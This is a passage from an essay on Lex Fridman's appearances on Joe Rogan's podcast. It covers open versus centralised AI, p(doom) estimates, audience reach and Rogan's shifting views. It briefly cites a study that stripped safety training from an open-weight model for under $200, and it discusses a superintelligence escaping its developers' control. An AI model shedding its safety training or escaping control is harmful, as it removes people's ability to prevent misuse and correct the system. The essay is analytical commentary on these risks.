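OpenAI's founders made Fridman's argument about good people before he did. In December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good and can act together. He expected many AI systems to restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way, and thought this safer than a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. OpenAI later became much more secretive. In March 2023, six weeks after JRE #1934, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly.

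If many people have comparable AI systems, no single owner can easily dominate the rest. But the goodness of most people does not prevent misuse, because a few people can do a great deal of harm. Fridman made this point about propaganda when he told Rogan that fewer than a hundred bots might be enough to spread a false story, and that a team of ten people running several accounts each could probably steer what the public believed about a project. Such a team could do more with a more capable AI system.

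Companies that keep their models on their own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. They lose these abilities once they publish the weights. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200.

Distribution may even make loss of control more likely. Suppose ten developers each build a superintelligence, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The figures are invented, and developers who learn from one another's mistakes would do better. But if nobody knows how to control such a system, giving it to more people does not solve that problem.

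Fridman also did not expect Musk's remedy, a merger of brain and machine, to arrive in time. He thought it would be at least fifty years before anyone could feed something like ChatGPT's knowledge directly into human thought, and he saw little need for it when phones already delivered so much. He put the medical uses about five years away, which proved too cautious. Neuralink implanted its first human patient a year later. The patient, who was paralysed, used the implant to move a computer cursor, which is still very far from Musk's third layer of the mind.

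The best reply on Fridman's behalf is that a single dominant developer can also misuse its system or lose control of it, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with. Independent researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model, but they can examine a secret one only on its owner's terms. Wide access also gives defenders the same tools as attackers. A hospital can use an AI system that finds software flaws to fix its computers before a criminal uses it to break in.

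This reply is strong where defence is about as quick and cheap as attack, as it sometimes is with software, but weak where attack is much easier. Someone who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Fridman's case for distribution therefore depends more on what bad people can do before others stop them than on how many people are good.

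### From "more likely than not" to about 10%

Rogan asked whether anyone who was paying attention could confidently say that this would all work out. "Not confidently, but more likely than not, yes," Fridman replied. Taken literally, his answer allows almost a 50% chance that it won't. Fridman complained that people who predict collapse seem more intelligent than they are, and said that the people building the technology are usually optimistic. Their optimism is poor evidence about the risk, since people who expect AI to end in disaster are less likely to take jobs building it. Fridman granted that builders need critics to keep them from going in a bad direction.

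Fridman was also calm about GPT-4. Rogan asked whether he should hide on a mountain when it came out, and Fridman said that it would not have superhuman intelligence and that "this is slow progress". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Fridman was right that it was not superhuman, but "slow" was a poor description of the progress, since GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam that its predecessor had failed.

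In 2025 Fridman gave a numerical estimate of the risk while interviewing Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Metacast's *#471* (2025), a podcast listing, dates the episode to 5 June. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman defines "p(doom)" as the probability that AGI, and then superintelligence, might destroy all of human civilisation. "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%," he said.

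He did not say over what period, or how he reached the figure. It answers a different question from "more likely than not", though it sounds much more hopeful. Rogan had asked earlier whether things would work out, and a world can go badly wrong without ending. If the company in Fridman's boardroom succeeded, it would rule a civilisation that still existed, so the danger he had stressed most in 2023 mostly falls outside his 10%.

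Fridman told Pichai that people should also consider the probability of doom without AI, since AI might make people kinder and resources less scarce, and so prevent wars that would otherwise destroy humanity. This is a fair point, but a 10% risk from AI is hard to offset. If humanity without AI had a 15% chance of destroying itself, and that danger were independent of the danger from AI, AI would have to cut the 15% to below about 5.6% to make people safer overall. If the other dangers totaled less than 10%, AI could not offset its own risk even by eliminating them.

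Pichai said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because all of humanity would unite to prevent the danger if it became great enough. Fridman agreed, saying that people come together as a threat becomes "more concrete and real". That has sometimes happened, but it requires people to see the threat while they can still act. In the story Fridman had told Rogan two years earlier, nobody outside a boardroom knew that the superintelligence existed.

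## How far his words travelled

By late 2026 Rogan's YouTube channel had about 21 million subscribers and 6.6 billion views, and Fridman's had 4.9 million subscribers and 855 million views. The gap was far larger when the two men first talked about AI. In October 2018 Fridman had just started a podcast. Rogan's was the second most downloaded on Apple's service that year, and Tubefilter (2018) described it as "booming" after Musk's visit.

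In April 2019, Rogan said the show had 190 million downloads a month. JRE Library's *Joe Rogan Experience Podcast Stats*, a fan site's tally, lists 221 episodes for that year, or about 18 a month, which gives roughly ten million downloads per new episode. The average audience was smaller, because people also downloaded older episodes and some never played what they downloaded, but a guest in 2019 could probably still expect an audience in the millions.

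Musk's audience on the show was much larger than Fridman's. Musk's first interview, in 2018, is the show's most-watched episode on YouTube. It had 69 million views by March 2026, about a twelfth of the total for Fridman's own channel. None of Fridman's appearances is among the seven most-watched episodes listed by JRE Library. The seventh has 33 million views, so each of his appearances must have had less than half as many as Musk's first.

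### The Spotify years and after

In May 2020 Rogan announced a licensing deal with Spotify worth an estimated $200 million. From December 2020 until February 2024, full episodes came out only on Spotify, and the YouTube channel carried highlights. Four of Fridman's ten visits fell in that period, including JRE #1934, the long conversation about ChatGPT. Spotify doesn't publish listening figures, so there is no public count of how many people heard him describe the superintelligence in the boardroom.

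MusicTech's *Joe Rogan’s exclusive Spotify deal is reducing his influence, data study suggests* describes how The Verge tried to measure the deal's effect. The Verge looked at how the Twitter followings of guests with fewer than 500,000 followers changed after a visit. It compared the year before the show became exclusive with the eight months after, and concluded that Rogan's influence had shrunk. The comedian Andrew Santino, for example, gained more than 1,100 followers after each of two visits in 2019 and nearly 1,700 after one in 2020, but fewer in 2021.

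The deal may not be the whole explanation. People may have listened to fewer podcasts as the pandemic eased, or Rogan's fans may have used Twitter less. A repeat guest also has fewer listeners left who don't already follow him, and Fridman had appeared five times before the show became exclusive.

Rogan seems to have recovered whatever he lost. In 2025 his show topped the podcast charts of Spotify, YouTube and Apple, the first time it had led all three, according to Pew Research Center. In March of that year, Pew asked 9,482 American adults about 30 news sources, including Rogan's show. It found that 57% had heard of the show and 12% regularly got news from it. Nationwide, that 12% would be roughly 30 million adults.

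Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to get news from Rogan's show. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22% of Republicans regularly did so, the same share as for CBS News, compared with 2% of Democrats. It also reports that 31% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats trusted the show as a source of news. The split may have been different during Fridman's early visits, since in 2020 Rogan was saying he would probably vote for Bernie Sanders. Fridman's own podcast was not among the 30 news sources in the survey, so the results can't be used to compare the two shows.

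The question was also about news, and listeners may not think of a three-hour conversation about robots and the human mind as news. The Reuters Institute asked a looser question and got a higher figure. In its American sample, 22% had come across news or commentary from Rogan in the week after the January 2025 presidential inauguration, and they were disproportionately young men. Fridman's latest visit, JRE #2260, came out that week, but the figure covers everything people saw or heard from Rogan, so it doesn't show how many heard Fridman.

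### What a clip leaves out

During the Spotify years, people who followed the show on its YouTube channel saw Fridman only in clips. The 2018 clip in which he argues for more attention to short-term threats is a good example of how clipping affects an argument.

In OGJRE's transcript, the clip opens with "But to get back to artificial intelligence", so the two men had already been on the subject, and the viewer misses whatever Fridman had said about it. Fridman complains in the clip that Sam Harris dwells on distant dangers. The clip ends while Rogan is vividly describing one such danger, robots that gain new abilities every year, and before Fridman can answer.

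The title, *The Short Term Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, is misleading in another way. Unfair decisions, the only short-term threat Fridman explains, take up about a sixth of the words, while robots take up more than a third. Someone who sees only the title also wouldn't know that he took the long-term threats seriously.

Clips also lose their dates. OGJRE's page gives the clip's age only as "6 years ago", so someone who finds it in 2026 may not realise that its account of neural networks and robots is out of date. A listener could at least check the year of a numbered episode.

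The clip is only about ten minutes long, and some of its viewers would never have started a three-hour episode. Not all of Rogan's audience came for AI. Another clip from the first visit, dated 24 October 2018, is about jiu-jitsu, which Fridman practises. One commenter couldn't tell whether he was "some engineer dude" or something to do with fighting. A few comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with most of Rogan's listeners never having heard of him.

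### What the visits did for Fridman's podcast

Fridman started his podcast in 2018 as *The Artificial Intelligence Podcast* and renamed it after himself in 2020. By February 2024 it had 3.6 million subscribers. The clearest recorded jump in its audience followed his interview with Musk in April 2019, six months after his first appearance on Rogan's show. The timing suggests that Musk initially did more for the podcast than Rogan had. But Rogan had Fridman back within a few weeks of the Musk interview, so he may have contributed to the growth that spring and summer.

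Rogan's show can draw people to a guest. Adam Szetela and Shiyu Ji of Cornell University found that sales of one book by the writer Graham Hancock rose by 519% within a week of an appearance. Andrew Yang, then a little-known presidential candidate, averaged 62 donations a day in the month before his interview and about 2,150 a day in the month after. Fridman's podcast was easy for such listeners to take up, because it was free and similar in form to Rogan's. The show note for JRE #2260, which TheTVDB reproduces, includes a link to Fridman's YouTube channel.

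There is no comparable before-and-after count for Fridman. The growth that would matter most, from October 2018 to April 2019, came when his podcast was small and few people were measuring it.

Rogan also appeared twice on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The two men recorded the first episode, *#127*, after one of Fridman's visits to the JRE, and it came out in 2020. Fridman introduced Rogan as an inspiration and listed artificial intelligence, along with chimps and psychedelics, among the "wild ideas" that Rogan was curious about. The second came out on 4 July 2022, less than six weeks after JRE #1824. In its introduction, Fridman credited Rogan's conversations with inspiring him "to be a better and kinder person".

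These tributes are about Rogan's character and manner and include no audience figures, but they support the idea that Rogan gave Fridman a model, the long, friendly interview with almost anybody. Fridman has since used it with Volodymyr Zelensky and Benjamin Netanyahu, and the Columbia Journalism Review counts him among podcasters whose platforms are at least as powerful as newsrooms. By 2025, when he put the chance of doom at 10%, he no longer needed Rogan's show to reach millions of people.

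### Rogan's own view of AI

Rogan heard Fridman on every visit, and he is the only listener whose opinions anyone can follow over the whole period. He is therefore the natural person to look at to see whether Fridman's arguments changed anybody's mind.

Rogan was frightened of AI before Fridman first came on the show, and he still was when ChatGPT came out. He also kept inviting guests who were more worried than Fridman. In 2019 he interviewed Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known. In 2024 and 2025 he interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose company had written a report for the US State Department on the security risks of advanced AI.

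Other guests took the opposite view. After Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrated it on the show, partly because he had opposed the Biden administration's plans for regulating AI. In the forum post *Joe Rogan on AI Safety*, the listener Michael_2358 (2025) recalls that Rogan seemed to agree with Andreessen. But in June 2025, on JRE #2331, Rogan learned of a clause in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. He was "astonished and appalled", by Michael_2358's account, and spent about twelve minutes on AI safety.

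Michael_2358 guessed that investors like Andreessen were behind the clause, and was surprised that Rogan did not make the connection. The post is one person's impression of two long conversations, so it is weak evidence that Rogan changed his mind. He may have disliked both Biden's rules and having no rules at all. The Senate struck out the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, but nothing links the vote to Rogan.

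His reaction is closer to Musk's 2018 argument for early oversight than to the reasons for hope Fridman gave in 2023, none of which depended on regulation.

A month later Rogan interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The show's description of the episode, *#2345* (2025), lists his book *AI: Unexplained, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and according to Speak's summary, also titled *#2345*, the conversation centred on existential risk. Fridman had interviewed Yampolskiy on his own podcast in June 2024, so Rogan could have found him that way. But guests have also gone from Rogan's show to Fridman's, as Musk and Bostrom did.

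In September 2026 Rogan told the physicist Carlo Rovelli about a "crazy hope" that people would eventually hand government work to AI, including foreign relations and perhaps decisions about war. *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his reasoning that leaving such decisions to humans has had disastrous results. He asked Rovelli to imagine that all international conflicts ended the moment AI took charge of them. He also admitted that AI taking over the world was "horrifying".

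The argument compares the real record of human governments with an AI government that works perfectly. If an AI system ended wars by doing what its owners wanted, those owners would control every army, which is Fridman's boardroom on a larger scale. If it acted for reasons of its own, it would be the system Musk said nobody could control. Amy Kremer, chair of Humans First, which campaigns for human control of AI, objected on different grounds. She told Fox News that AI has no conscience and no accountability to the American people.

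Eight years after Fridman's first visit, and three and a half years after Fridman called centralised power the big concern, Rogan was hoping for about as much centralisation as anyone could propose. He may have understood Fridman and disagreed, or he may have been thinking aloud, as he often does. Either way, this suggests that Fridman's main warning had little lasting effect on him.

There is also no clear credit to Fridman. Neither Scribner nor Michael_2358 mentions him, and the show's description of the Yampolskiy episode doesn't either. Such short accounts would easily leave out a passing remark from a three-hour conversation. But Rogan had credited Harris and Musk for his fear of AI before Fridman's first visit.

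There is less evidence about the rest of the audience. To find out whether Fridman changed listeners' minds, researchers would have had to question them before and after an episode and compare them with similar people who missed it. Pew asked where people got their news and which sources they trusted, not what they had come to believe about AI. Many listeners will also have heard Musk, Bostrom or Yampolskiy, so a poll taken today could not show who had persuaded them. Even with a well-timed survey, it would have been difficult to separate Fridman's influence from Rogan's in JRE #1934, because anyone who heard Fridman's reassurances also heard Rogan's fears.
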